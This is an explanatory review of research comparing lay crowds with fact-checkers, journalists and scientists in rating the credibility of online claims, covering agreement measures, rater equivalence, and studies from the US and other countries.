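# Combining expert and crowd judgements of the credibility of online claims

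## Credibility ratings, the people who give them, and how verdicts are scored

A credibility rating is a person's score for how accurate or trustworthy a claim, an article or a source is. Social media platforms use these ratings to decide which posts to label with a warning or show to fewer people, and researchers use them to study misinformation. The ratings may come from experts, a large number of ordinary people, or both. Experts are scarce. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide for the Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked them since 2014. Many ordinary people can be recruited at little cost, but any one of them is often wrong.

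One claim held that members of the US Congress voted themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022. Their salaries had not changed since 2009, although the 2022 spending bill did increase their office budgets. The fact-checking site Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact, another such site, rated it Mostly False because of the office budgets.

As an invented example, suppose a platform asks three fact-checkers and twenty laypeople to rate the claim from 1 (false) to 7 (true). The fact-checkers give it 1, 2 and 2, an average of 1.7. Among the laypeople, four answer 1, three answer 2, three answer 3, three answer 4, four answer 5, two answer 6 and one answers 7, an average of 3.5. Pooling all 23 ratings gives 3.3, close to the laypeople's average because they outnumber the fact-checkers. Averaging the two group averages gives 2.6. The right single verdict depends on what question the raters answered,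 what they knew when they answered it, and whether the gap of 1.8 points is due to chance or to something that one of the groups has in common.

### What people rate

A claim is a single assertion. An article usually contains several claims, and a source is the publisher or website behind the article. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* that an article can mislead without asserting anything false, for instance by asking a question that invites the wrong inference.

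Rating sources takes the least work, since one score covers everything a publisher puts out. But Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, argue that source ratings are too coarse for judging articles, because quality varies a great deal within one outlet. People also tend to distrust publishers they haven't heard of, so accurate newcomers get low ratings. AI systems, too, can cite good sources and still make false claims. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked four of them about politics and current affairs, and graded the answers using AI judges calibrated on experts' labels. Claude Opus 4.7 cited the highest-scoring sources, with an average of 81.5 out of 100, yet 41.1% of its answers contained at least one false claim. ChatGPT's sources averaged 74.3, and 8.9% of its answers contained a false claim.

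Two verdicts on what looks like the same claim can be about slightly different things. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, matched 749 Snopes claims with PolitiFact claims and found identical ratings for 69.6% of them. They checked the other 228 by hand and found that the two sites' rating scales did not correspond in 98 cases, the sites had focused on different aspects in 59 (including the pay raise), and key information in the claims differed in 57. After allowing for these differences and for timing, they found only one real contradiction. This is reassuring about fact-checkers, but less so for anyone who scores a crowd against the published labels, which still differ in about three cases out of ten.

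The wording of the question matters too. Researchers have defined credibility through believability, fairness, reliability, accuracy and dozens of other concepts. Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, asked raters for an article's credibility on a five-point scale from very low to very high. Resnick's team asked how misleading an article was, from 1 to 7. They asked separately how much harm it would do if people were misinformed on the topic, so that raters would not call a falsehood less misleading because it was trivial. Allen's team asked whether the article described something that actually happened, and whether it was true, accurate, reliable, trustworthy, objective and unbiased. The seven answers were so consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this, was 0.96) that the team averaged them into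 one score. Separate scores would be hard to check against expert judgement, because, as *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) notes of a different set of seven dimensions of truthfulness, there are no separate expert verdicts for each dimension.

### Who does the rating

A professional fact-checker is paid to research claims and publish or report a verdict. Allen's team hired three, who had logged over 2,000 hours of fact-checking between them. They read each article in full, searched for evidence and wrote down what they found, at first with a 30-minute limit per article. Journalists have some of the same skills but are not necessarily fact-checkers. The four in Resnick's study had just finished a selective mid-career fellowship, and one had attended a fact-checking bootcamp. The two kinds of rater seem close to interchangeable, since the journalists' average rating correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers'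 average on Allen's 207 articles.

A domain expert knows the subject of the claim. Bhuiyan's team recruited three climate scientists and three journalists to rate 50 articles on climate and the environment. To explain their ratings, the scientists mostly cited the article's evidence and the accuracy of its claims, while the journalists stressed the publication's reputation. An article can do well on evidence and accuracy but badly on reputation, or the reverse.

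A lay crowd has no training in fact-checking or the subject. A politically balanced crowd is a lay crowd in which each political side has equal numbers or equal weight. Allen's team balanced theirs by drawing half of each article's raters from people who preferred the Democratic Party and half from people who preferred the Republican Party.

Studies differ as much in what laypeople do before answering as in who those laypeople are. In Allen's experiment, they saw only the headline and opening sentence, and took a median of 23.5 seconds per article. The comparison with fact-checkers therefore mixes two differences, training and research. Resnick's design separates them. One group of lay raters opened the article and judged it. A second had to search for evidence and paste in the best link before judging, as the journalists did. A third reviewed links that the second group had found. Searching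 brought laypeople closer to the journalists. Earlier work by Wineburg and McGrew, which Resnick's team cites, gives a reason to expect this. It found that journalists check an article by looking outside it, while students and even history professors rely more on signals within it.

### The missing answer key

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tasks where the true answer eventually becomes available, such as diagnosing a tumour that is later biopsied or forecasting an event, from tasks where only human judgements exist. Rating online claims mostly belongs to the second kind. Salary records show whether Congress got a raise, but no record shows whether a claim about it should be labelled "False" or "Mostly False".

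Researchers score ratings against a benchmark, usually an expert verdict, and "accuracy" nearly always means agreement with that benchmark. Some studies use the published verdicts of an organisation such as PolitiFact, which don't show any disagreement among its staff. This doesn't work for fresh news, because nobody knows whether a fact-checking organisation will ever check a given article. For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, the researchers hired six fact-checkers to judge articles soon after publication and used their most common answer. Other studies let senior staff settle disputes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026), a junior fact-checker working alone labelled many of the posts, so the researchers estimated error rates from how senior review had changed junior labels elsewhere and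 used them to correct the rest.

Experts disagree enough for the choice of expert to matter. Allen's three fact-checkers rated articles as true, misleading, false or not sure. All three picked the same category for 49.3% of articles, and each picked a different one for 8.7%. Wilde's specialists, who had fact-checking experience and only two options, did not agree much either. Most of their disputes were about how strictly to judge a claim rather than about the facts. For example, two careful people can read the same evidence and differ on whether it shows that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. More senior experts made the final decision.

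Resnick's team borrows the phrase "alloyed gold standard" for such benchmarks. A calculation from the Kong paper shows that they can give a perfect rater and a less accurate one the same score. If the benchmark is right about 90% of items, a rater who is right about everything will score 90% against it. A rater who is right only 80% of the time could also score 90%, by repeating all the benchmark's mistakes and making as many again on other items.

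### Four measures of agreement

Five invented articles illustrate how the usual measures work. Experts and the crowd both rate each article's accuracy from 1 to 7, and an average of 4 or more counts as "true".

| Article | Fact-checkers' average | Crowd's average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 |

- Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (in perfect step). Here it is 0.74.
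- Percentage agreement is the share of items on which both sides reach the same verdict. They differ only on C, so it is 80%.
- Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, is the agreement beyond what luck would produce, as a share of the most that was possible beyond luck. The fact-checkers call two articles in five true and the crowd three in five, so luck alone would give (2/5 × 3/5) + (3/5 × 2/5) = 48% agreement, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.62.
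- AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen untrue one. The crowd orders five of the six possible pairs correctly (it puts C above B), which gives 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5.

These measures can change independently. If the crowd rated every article one point more harshly, correlation and AUC would stay the same, because the order and spacing of the scores would not change. But B would fall below the cutoff, so agreement would drop to 60% and kappa would fall to 0.17. A study that reports only correlation therefore cannot show whether a crowd is uniformly too strict or too lenient.

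When one verdict is rare, kappa can be low even though raters agree on most claims. If two raters each flag 4 claims out of 100 as false and have 2 of them in common, they agree on 96% of claims, but kappa is only 0.48. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) describes such values as potentially misleading and adds a measure of agreement on the flagged items alone. That measure is 0.5 in this example, so the low kappa is arguably justified. For panels of more than two raters, researchers use related measures. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38 for Allen's fact-checkers, whose scores correlated at 0.62. Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles ordered scales, was 0.39 for Wilde's specialists on their final test set.

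### Why averaging removes only part of the error

Resnick's team describes a rating with a simple model, which in plain terms reads:

rating = truth + shared bias of the group + random error

Truth is the hypothetical correct score for the item. Shared bias is the distance between that score and the average the whole pool of such raters would give the item. Random error is the distance between one rater's score and the pool's average, caused by individual differences, tiredness or distraction. Nobody can observe any of the three directly.

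Averaging reduces random error because some people rate the pay-raise claim too high and others too low, and these errors largely cancel. Shared bias doesn't cancel because it pushes everyone's ratings the same way. If twenty people are each one point too generous, plus or minus some noise, their average is still about one point too generous. Recruiting another two thousand people with the same bias makes the average more precise but leaves it about one point too high.

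In the invented panel, the twenty lay ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.9. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so the lay average of 3.5 has a typical random error of 1.9/√20, or roughly 0.4. With 2,000 raters it would be 0.04. The 1.8-point gap between the lay average and the fact-checkers' is hard to explain by chance, even allowing for noise among the three fact-checkers. At least one group probably has a shared bias on this claim, but it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. Many laypeople may, for example, half remember a headline about more money for Congress.

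Real ratings behave much as the model predicts. Among Resnick and colleagues' lay raters who searched for evidence, the ratings of two random individuals correlated at 0.47, and the average ratings of two random crowds of eighteen correlated at 0.94. The correlation between eighteen liberals and eighteen conservatives was lower, at 0.88, because the two sides have biases that they do not share. Even a correlation of 0.94 does not show that the crowds were accurate, since two crowds from the same pool have the same shared bias and would agree even where both were wrong.

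In the model, a politically balanced average cancels errors when liberals rate an item too high and conservatives rate it too low by the same amount, but it doesn't remove errors that both groups share. The benchmark can also be biased, because the average journalist's verdict is the truth plus any bias that journalists share, so a crowd with the same bias can get a better score.

### Rater equivalence

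A correlation of 0.7 with an expert is hard to interpret on its own. Rater equivalence expresses it as the number of raters of one kind whose average predicts a held-out expert as well as a given panel does. Resnick, Kong and colleagues developed the method to compare automated classifiers with human panels, and the misinformation study applied it to laypeople and journalists. In that study, each of 368 articles had 54 lay ratings in each of the three conditions, drawn from a pool of roughly 400 to 500 laypeople per condition. Four journalists rated the same articles.

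1. Set one journalist aside as the target.
2. For every article, draw *k* lay ratings at random and average them.
3. Correlate these averages, across all the articles, with the target's ratings.
4. Repeat with up to 200 random draws and with each journalist in turn as the target. The mean correlation is the "power" of a lay panel of size *k*.
5. Do this for every *k* from 1 to 54 and plot the results. This is the power curve.

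Panels of journalists go through the same test. One journalist's ratings predicted another's with a correlation of 0.65, the average of two reached 0.70 and the average of three reached 0.73. Each of these values is a horizontal line on the plot, and the rater equivalence is the panel size at which the lay curve crosses that line. For laypeople who read the articles without searching, the curve crossed the one-journalist line at 7.69, which means using eight raters on 69% of articles and seven on the rest. The team recomputed the curves on 500 random resamples of the articles to see how much the result depended on which articles were chosen.

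A power curve rises steeply at first, as averaging removes random error, and then flattens. The height of the plateau depends on how much the crowd's shared bias differs from the journalists' across articles. If the plateau is below a line, adding more raters will not bring the curve up to that line.

A fair comparison scores the crowd and the experts against the same kind of target. One journalist's ratings correlate at 0.65 with another journalist's, but the same ratings correlate at 0.73 with the average of the other three, because the average is less noisy. A study therefore gives the crowd an unfair advantage if it scores the crowd against an average of experts but scores a single expert against another single expert.

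The Kong paper argues against scoring everyone by the experts' majority verdict, because a majority hides how divided the experts were. If 60% of experts would call an item misleading, someone who always answers "misleading" agrees with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, but would appear right nearly always when scored against the majority of a very large panel. Scoring against one expert at a time and averaging the scores avoids this distortion. The argument assumes either that the task has no objective answer or that missing an obvious case is worse than missing a borderline one. The paper proves that if an objective answer exists but is unavailable, and all mistakes are equally harmful, no size of expert panel is guaranteed to give the right score. It treats such settings as uncommon. That seems fair for credibility ratings, mostly because a platform does worse by letting a blatant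 hoax through than by misjudging a "Mostly False" claim.

The number of laypeople needed to match one expert also depends on how well the experts predict one another. Resnick's team had only four journalists, and one or two unusual ones could have lowered the 0.65. With more training or more time per article, the journalists might have agreed more closely, and matching one of them would then have taken a larger crowd of the same laypeople.

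## Experiments comparing crowds with professional fact-checkers

Two studies from 2021 reached opposite conclusions about whether ordinary people can substitute for fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues found that a small, politically balanced crowd agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues found that none of their crowds performed as well as a single fact-checker. Resnick and colleagues had other laypeople and four journalists rate articles from both studies, and these ratings can be used to test several explanations for the disagreement.

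### A small crowd reading headlines

Facebook gave Allen's team links to 796 articles. Its algorithms had favoured articles that were about civic or health topics, looked likely to be false, or were spreading widely. The team discarded articles without a factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, along with some dead links, and picked 207 of the remaining 463 at random. They recruited 1,128 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated 20 articles, which gave about 100 ratings per article. Half of the raters saw only the headline and opening sentence, and the other half also saw the publisher's web domain.

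The three fact-checkers' scores correlated at 0.62 on average, the level the crowd had to reach. To simulate crowds of different sizes, the team drew equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans at random for each article and averaged their ratings. They then correlated these averages with the fact-checkers' average across all the articles, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each crowd size.

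When raters could see the publisher, a crowd of eight reached a correlation of 0.58, which was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' own 0.62. When the publisher was hidden, it took twelve people to get a correlation that was not significantly different (0.57). With 22 people and the publisher visible, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly above 0.62. I would not read much into the exact figures of eight and twelve, because they depend on the number of articles. With fewer articles, the results would have been noisier, and even smaller crowds would not have differed significantly from the fact-checkers.

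There is a bigger problem with the comparison. The crowd's 0.66 is a correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, while the 0.62 is a correlation between one fact-checker and another, and an average is easier to predict. A standard formula shows how much easier. If each member of a panel correlates at *r* with an outside rater, and any two members correlate at *ρ* with each other, then the average of *k* members correlates with the outside rater at

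*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*))

If a fourth fact-checker were just like the other three, her scores would correlate at 0.62 with each of theirs and at 0.62 × √(3 / 2.24) = 0.72 with their average. The crowd of 22 had a lower correlation with the average than that. By the same formula, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with the average of the three would correlate at only about 0.57 with one of them, compared with 0.62 for a fellow fact-checker.

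An appendix to Allen's paper instead compares the crowd with single fact-checkers, as Resnick and colleagues do throughout. They point out that in the appendix's comparison, crowds of fifty do slightly worse than one fact-checker. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the system that lets users of the social network X write and rate notes on misleading posts, still cites Allen's paper as showing that a small balanced crowd can match professionals.

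The crowd came close to matching the professional fact-checkers, which is impressive for people who read two sentences and did no research. At the rates the team paid, ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

Because a platform that labels articles needs a verdict as well as a score, the team tested how well the crowd's average rating separated articles that most fact-checkers called true from the rest. With 26 raters, the AUC was 0.86 with the publisher visible and 0.83 without. Larger crowds would have added little. The result depended heavily on how clear-cut the articles were, which a platform can't know in advance. AUC reached 0.90 to 0.92 on the 102 articles where all three fact-checkers gave the same verdict, but only 0.74 to 0.78 on the 105 where they were split. The crowd's verdict was correct for 82.6% of articles in an all-unanimous set and 74.2% in an all-split set.

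Nobody outside Facebook could audit how the company chose the articles, and Allen and colleagues acknowledge that it could have supplied an easy set to make crowdsourcing look good. When they repeated the analysis on headlines that researchers had selected for an earlier study, the crowd did substantially better, so Facebook's set was harder than at least some of the material academics use.

### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

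Godel's team tested whether a crowd could judge a story while it was still spreading. Each day, they took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of three groups of low-quality sources: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear slant. Earlier research had found that these sources published false stories, though not only false ones. According to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the team registered its selection rule in advance, which left little room to pick articles that suited them.

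Six fact-checkers and about 90 American adults recruited through a survey firm judged each of the study's 135 articles within 72 hours of its publication. The study collected 12,883 lay judgements. The benchmark was the fact-checkers' most common answer. The researchers then simulated crowds of up to 25 people and, in the simplest version, took each crowd's most common answer as its verdict.

*A Modest Ox* (2021), an essay by two of the researchers, Sanderson and Tucker, gives the main figures. Random crowds and politically balanced crowds both agreed with the benchmark on less than 63% of articles, and crowds of people with high political knowledge agreed on 64%. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time.

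The team also trained machine-learning algorithms to turn the crowd's answers into a verdict. Two of them reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that a single fact-checker scored on the same articles. But most of the algorithms did no better than the simple rules, and the best two out of many will usually look a little better than they are. The fact-checkers might also have done better with more time. They researched the articles online but did not call original sources, which they would do for a published fact-check.

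With only 135 articles, luck could account for some of the difference between crowds and professionals. Resnick and colleagues calculate that someone with a true accuracy of 65% could easily score from 57% to 73% on a sample of that size. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because it treats each article as a single hit or miss, while the published scores average over many simulated crowds or several fact-checkers. Even so, a ten-point gap remains uncertain.

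### What searching for evidence adds

Resnick's team used three groups of lay raters to test how well laypeople would do if they worked more like fact-checkers, which the other two studies did not do. One group only skimmed the article, for about a minute. After skimming it, the searchers had up to five minutes to look for evidence, and the link reviewers saw up to four of the links the searchers had found. The team chose the links most popular with liberals, with moderates, with conservatives and overall, so that reviewers would see evidence from outside their own political side.

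The table gives the correlation between two lay raters, the correlation between one lay rater and one journalist, and the rater equivalences for panels of one, two and three journalists.

| Condition | Two lay raters | Lay rater and journalist | Equal to one journalist | Equal to two | Equal to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 7.69 | over 54 | over 54 |
| Own search | 0.46 | 0.52 | 3.40 | 7.08 | 15.22 |
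| Shared links | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3.80 | 13.55 | over 54 |

When laypeople searched instead of only reading the articles, it took fewer than half as many to match one journalist. Sixteen who searched did better than a panel of three journalists, but 54 who only read the articles did not.

When the team resampled the articles, the number of searchers equivalent to one journalist ranged from 2.5 to 4.6, while the number of readers ranged from 3.9 to 24.6. The number of searchers equivalent to three journalists ranged from 8.3 to 53.4. So it is fairly safe to say that a handful of searchers can replace one journalist, but the estimate of 15 searchers for three journalists could be far off. The result for one journalist was similar with different experts. On the articles from Allen's study, 3.55 searchers or 5.46 readers matched one of that study's fact-checkers.

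Having raters do research does not necessarily make a verdict more expensive. The team paid $0.50 for a rating without research and $1 for one with it, but matching one journalist would have cost about $4 either way.

However, some of the improvement could come from losing the least careful people, because the searchers' instructions were more complicated and more of them dropped out or failed the qualification quiz. The team had to assign 2,185 people to the search condition to get 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 to get 623 for reading only. Searching may also help less with a story that is only hours old, when there is little reliable evidence to find. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* found that searching can even make misinformation seem more true.

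People who all reviewed the same links agreed more with one another than searchers did, and their liberal and conservative averages were also more closely correlated (0.90, compared with 0.88 for searchers and 0.82 for readers). One link reviewer predicted a journalist about as well as one searcher did. But panels of five searchers did better than panels of five link reviewers in 98% of the resamples, and no panel of link reviewers matched three journalists.

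The earlier formula explains how this can happen. As a panel grows, its correlation with a journalist approaches *r*/√*ρ*, where *r* is one lay rater's correlation with the journalist and *ρ* is the correlation between two lay raters. Using the unrounded figures, this limit is 0.521/√0.458 = 0.77 for searchers, 0.524/√0.510 = 0.73 for people with shared links, and 0.71 for people who only read the article. A panel of three journalists reaches 0.73, so only the searchers' limit is clearly higher.

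The shared links made laypeople agree more with each other but brought their ratings no closer to the journalists', so the extra agreement was shared bias when judged against the journalists' ratings. Resnick and colleagues suggest that looking at the same few links led people to make the same mistakes, whereas people who search separately make different ones. They suspect it would work best for each person to search first and then look at what others have found.

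A platform that took agreement among raters as its only sign of quality would have chosen the shared links. That choice would have done little harm with a panel of two or three people, but it would have been wrong for a panel of twenty.

### Choosing better raters

A platform could also try to recruit better laypeople. Allen's team found that agreement with the fact-checkers was higher among raters who knew more about politics, preferred the Democratic Party, or scored well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people think a problem through instead of going with their first intuition. A crowd of 26 such people did not do significantly better than a mixed crowd of 26, but selecting raters this way roughly halved the number needed to reach the fact-checkers' level.

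One would expect this if the better raters mainly have less random error. Averaging removes most of that error from a large crowd, so selecting raters saves money without raising the best achievable accuracy by much. The figures from Godel and colleagues fit this explanation. Their two best algorithms both scored 68%, one using 25 ordinary people and the other using ten people with high political knowledge. The researchers see the advantage of knowledgeable raters as a reason for caution about crowds that represent the whole population. That seems a bit strong, given that knowledge added only a point or so under the simple rules.

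Selecting by politics has a larger effect, at least when journalists provide the benchmark. In Resnick's experiment, about two liberal searchers matched one journalist, but it took between five and six conservative searchers to do the same. Seven liberals matched three journalists, while eighteen conservatives did not match two. Liberals may have been better informed, or they may have shared a political leaning with the journalists, and the ratings don't show which. One of the main attractions of a balanced crowd is that it is hard to accuse of political bias, and hiring only liberals would give that up. Allen's team decided not to pay its raters for agreeing with the fact-checkers, because that would have exposed the crowd to the same accusation.

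### Why the first two studies disagree

Much of the contradiction comes from the scoring. When everyone is scored against the same target, the headline-reading crowd in Allen's study also does a little worse than a single fact-checker, so both studies put crowds below professionals. Godel's team also scored the two groups slightly differently. They compared the crowd with the most common answer of the whole fact-checking panel, but compared each fact-checker with a smaller panel that excluded their own vote. A smaller panel is noisier, which probably made the professionals look slightly worse than they were. Resnick and colleagues note that the tie-breaking rule, which counted a two-two split as "not misinformation", could have had the opposite effect.

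Scoring doesn't explain why one crowd came close and the other trailed by about ten points. The rule for turning ratings into a verdict may be part of the reason. Allen's team fitted the cutoff between "true" and "not true" to the fact-checkers' verdicts and tested it on other articles. The best cutoff was slightly above the middle of the scale, which suggests that the crowd was a little too generous. Godel's team used the crowd's most common answer, which leaves any generosity uncorrected. Algorithms trained on expert verdicts can correct for it, which might be why the best ones nearly matched the professionals.

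The choice of articles matters. Sanderson and Tucker report, from unpublished work, that people are much better at judging mainstream news than news from low-quality sources, and their study used only the latter. The original collection also included popular articles from mainstream outlets, which Godel's team left out of its analysis but Resnick's team had people rate. It took fewer than four readers to match one journalist on the whole collection, but 16.49 on the 98 articles from non-mainstream sites alone. Recognising a familiar outlet probably helps people a lot when good and bad sources are mixed, but not when every source is doubtful.

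Journalists also had difficulty with the non-mainstream articles, on which their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.47, compared with 0.65 overall. Godel's team tried crowds of up to 25, more than the 16 or 17 readers needed for these articles, so difficult articles alone should not have made its crowds perform worse than one fact-checker. When laypeople did individual research, fewer than four were enough even on these articles.

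How much people read is unlikely to explain the gap. The crowd that read whole articles did worse than the one that saw only headlines, but across the studies reading more seems, if anything, to help. On the same Facebook articles, about eight people who opened the article matched a journalist, while fifty who saw the headline and opening sentence fell slightly short of a fact-checker. A full article from a deceptive site may be more convincing than its headline, but none of the three studies tested this.

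The remaining differences are the age of the stories and the quality of the raters. Godel's raters had to judge articles within three days, often before anyone had published a correction. Many of the articles in Allen's study were months or years old. Resnick's lay raters saw the low-quality articles between three weeks and four months after publication, and did well. But they had also passed a quiz on the instructions, answered at least two of four political knowledge questions, and used a rating form that the team had refined over several months. They also knew they could lose the work if their predictions of other people's opinions were too far off, which may have kept them attentive.

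Crowds can sometimes judge recent claims well. In *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) found that crowd workers accurately judged statements about COVID-19 that were recent at the time. The workers had to provide evidence for their answers, so the task was closer to the search condition than to a quick reading. Professionals also find very recent stories harder to judge, so a crowd can match them with lower accuracy.

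The cleanest test would compare early and late ratings of the same articles by the same kind of people. Resnick's team proposes comparing its ratings with the earlier ones. This would come close, but the two groups of raters came from different pools. Until someone does this, I think the most reasonable reading is that scoring created most of the apparent contradiction and unreliable sources made the task harder. On this reading, the freshness of the articles, less carefully screened raters and a crude verdict rule explain the rest in unknown proportions.

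### Later tests and other countries

*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2024), the best-known review of this research, concludes that crowd ratings correlate strongly with fact-checkers' ratings across different designs, sets of articles and groups of people. A summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, puts a sufficient crowd at twenty people. The review also warns that a popular belief can be wrong and that political groups can coordinate to mark down content they dislike. Three of its four authors had worked on the headline experiment, and its conclusion rests on correlations, which don't show whether a crowd is too lenient.

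Results vary much more among studies that report the share of correct verdicts. *Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues, 2024) collects figures for true-or-false verdicts. Crowds were right 57%, 58% and 63% of the time in three studies, and 83% and 84% of the time in two others. The 83% comes from Allen and colleagues and covers only articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, so it somewhat overstates that crowd's overall accuracy. Even so, a range of 57% to 84% is large for what is supposed to be the same method.

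La Barbera and colleagues suspected that poor execution caused the low scores. In two of the weak studies, each worker filled in several questionnaires and then gave 99 answers, rating eleven statements on nine scales each. The statements dated from 2007 to 2015, and the workers came from Mechanical Turk, where recent research had found problems with data quality. The team reran both studies with a better recruitment platform and an improved task, and agreement with experts rose significantly. They changed several things at once, so their results don't show which change mattered. They also say they set out to make crowdsourcing work where it had failed, so the result describes what a careful team can achieve rather than how a typical crowd performs.

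Most of this evidence is American. The largest test elsewhere is by Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*. About 8,500 people in 16 countries rated the accuracy of COVID-19 headlines drawn from a set of 30 false and 15 true ones. In every country, average ratings separated true headlines from false ones with high accuracy.

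The researchers deliberately used claims that were clearly true or clearly false, so the task was easier than the one platforms face. Belief in the false headlines also varied much more between countries than belief in the true ones. Participants in India believed the false headlines more than twice as much as participants in the United Kingdom did. A crowd can rate every false headline below every true one and still give the false ones fairly high scores, so a platform that used one cutoff worldwide could let through far more false claims in some countries than in others.

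*In Crowd Veritas* describes an experiment in which American workers used a custom search engine to check statements by American and Australian politicians. The workers' agreement with the experts' verdicts followed a similar pattern for both countries. The workers agreed little with one another on the exact degree of truth, but they separated true from false well once the researchers merged neighbouring categories.

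*Monitoring misinformation, building discernment* (Kruger, Howe and Saletta, 2026) describes how researchers trained volunteers during the 2025 Australian federal election to report and classify misleading posts from their own social media feeds. Ninety active participants submitted 592 posts and more than 3,000 assessments. The researchers compared the crowd's verdict with that of one postgraduate researcher on 30 posts, and the two agreed in 81% of cases.

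This result is weak evidence, though it seems close to the better results above. The crowd had labelled 24 of the 30 posts false, and the reported kappa of 0.42 implies that chance alone would have given about 67% agreement. Volunteers could see each other's classifications before adding their own, so their errors were probably not independent. Thirteen of the ninety volunteers had professional or research experience with misinformation, so this was not purely a lay crowd. The study is more convincing on coverage, because the volunteers found every major election narrative that the Australian Associated Press, a news agency with a fact-checking team, covered in the same period.

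The experiment *Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduce people's confidence in misinformation as much as expert ones do, but this doesn't show that the crowd's verdicts are equally accurate. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) studies giving lay raters summaries of the evidence written by a language model, and *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) replaces the human crowd with agents that run on such models. Both approaches could make verdicts cheaper. But if everyone reads the same summary, or every agent runs on the same model, many of their errors are likely to be shared, as they seem to have been with the shared links, and a larger crowd would then add less than its size suggests.

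## How the kind of claim and the kind of expert change the result

The experiments so far have mostly measured laypeople's ratings against those of fact-checkers or journalists. Scientists can judge the same article differently, and a crowd that agrees closely with journalists may agree much less with scientists. Results also depend on whether people rate a whole news site, a video or a single sentence from a politician.

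### Scientists and journalists on the same climate articles

Bhuiyan and colleagues compared their three climate scientists and three journalists with two crowds, one of 49 students recruited mainly through journalism schools and one of 26 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork. Everyone rated all 50 articles, with a suggested limit of 10 to 15 minutes for each. The team chose climate because scientists largely agree on the facts, while the public does not.

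The team drew random crowds of 1 to 25 people, averaged their ratings and measured how closely the resulting ranking of the articles matched each expert panel's.

| Raters | Correlation with three journalists | Correlation with three scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 15 students | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 15 freelancers | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Three journalists | – | 0.77 |

Increasing the crowd from 15 to 25 laypeople did not bring its judgements any closer to the scientists'. The remaining difference was mostly bias that the laypeople shared, at least when judged against these scientists.

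The crowds compare better in the bottom row, where professional journalists predicted the scientists' ratings only slightly better than fifteen freelancers did, so the main divide was between the scientists and everyone else.

The scientists also agreed less with one another. Each journalist's ratings correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with those of the other two, compared with 0.62 to 0.72 for the scientists. A panel that agrees less is harder to predict, but if the journalists had agreed as little as the scientists, the crowds' average correlation with them would have fallen only from 0.87 to about 0.84, still far above the 0.72 with the scientists. By the formula in the previous section, a fourth scientist would correlate with the average of these three at somewhere between 0.72 and 0.77, and a second panel of three at about 0.85. Fifteen laypeople could therefore roughly replace one scientist,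 but adding more laypeople would never be enough to replace a panel of three.

The experts' written reasons help explain the gap. The team sorted 147 explanations into eight categories and tested which categories went with higher or lower ratings. When a scientist criticised an article's evidence, the rating was about one point lower on the five-point scale. Complaints about accuracy and one-sidedness also went with lower ratings. For the journalists, the only statistically significant factor was a favourable mention of the publication's reputation, which went with a rating 0.78 points higher.

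For example, all three journalists gave a BBC article 5 out of 5, and all three scientists gave it 3. One objection was that the word "hothouse" in the headline suggested runaway warming, which cannot happen on Earth. The scientists rated an article in the Daily Wire, a right-wing outlet, 1.67 points higher than the journalists did. One scientist thought it was a reasonable report of a flawed study, while a journalist marked it down for what the site had published before.

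Laypeople probably sided with the journalists because they can recognise a familiar publisher more easily than they can assess a climate study. This is a guess, because the team asked only the experts for their reasons.

Some of the gap between the scientists' and journalists' scores may have little to do with truth. The scientists gave middling scores to several plain news reports because the reports lacked depth, while the journalists gave them full marks as good examples of their type. Both groups were asked to rate "credibility" and had to decide for themselves what that meant. A question about accuracy alone might have brought their scores closer together.

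Narrower questions are not an easy fix, though. The team also asked the crowds about features of each article, such as how emotional the headline was and how well it represented the text. People agreed fairly well about emotion, but their answers were weak predictors of the experts' credibility ratings. Of the four features tested, the best predictor was how well the headline represented the text, which was also the feature people agreed on least.

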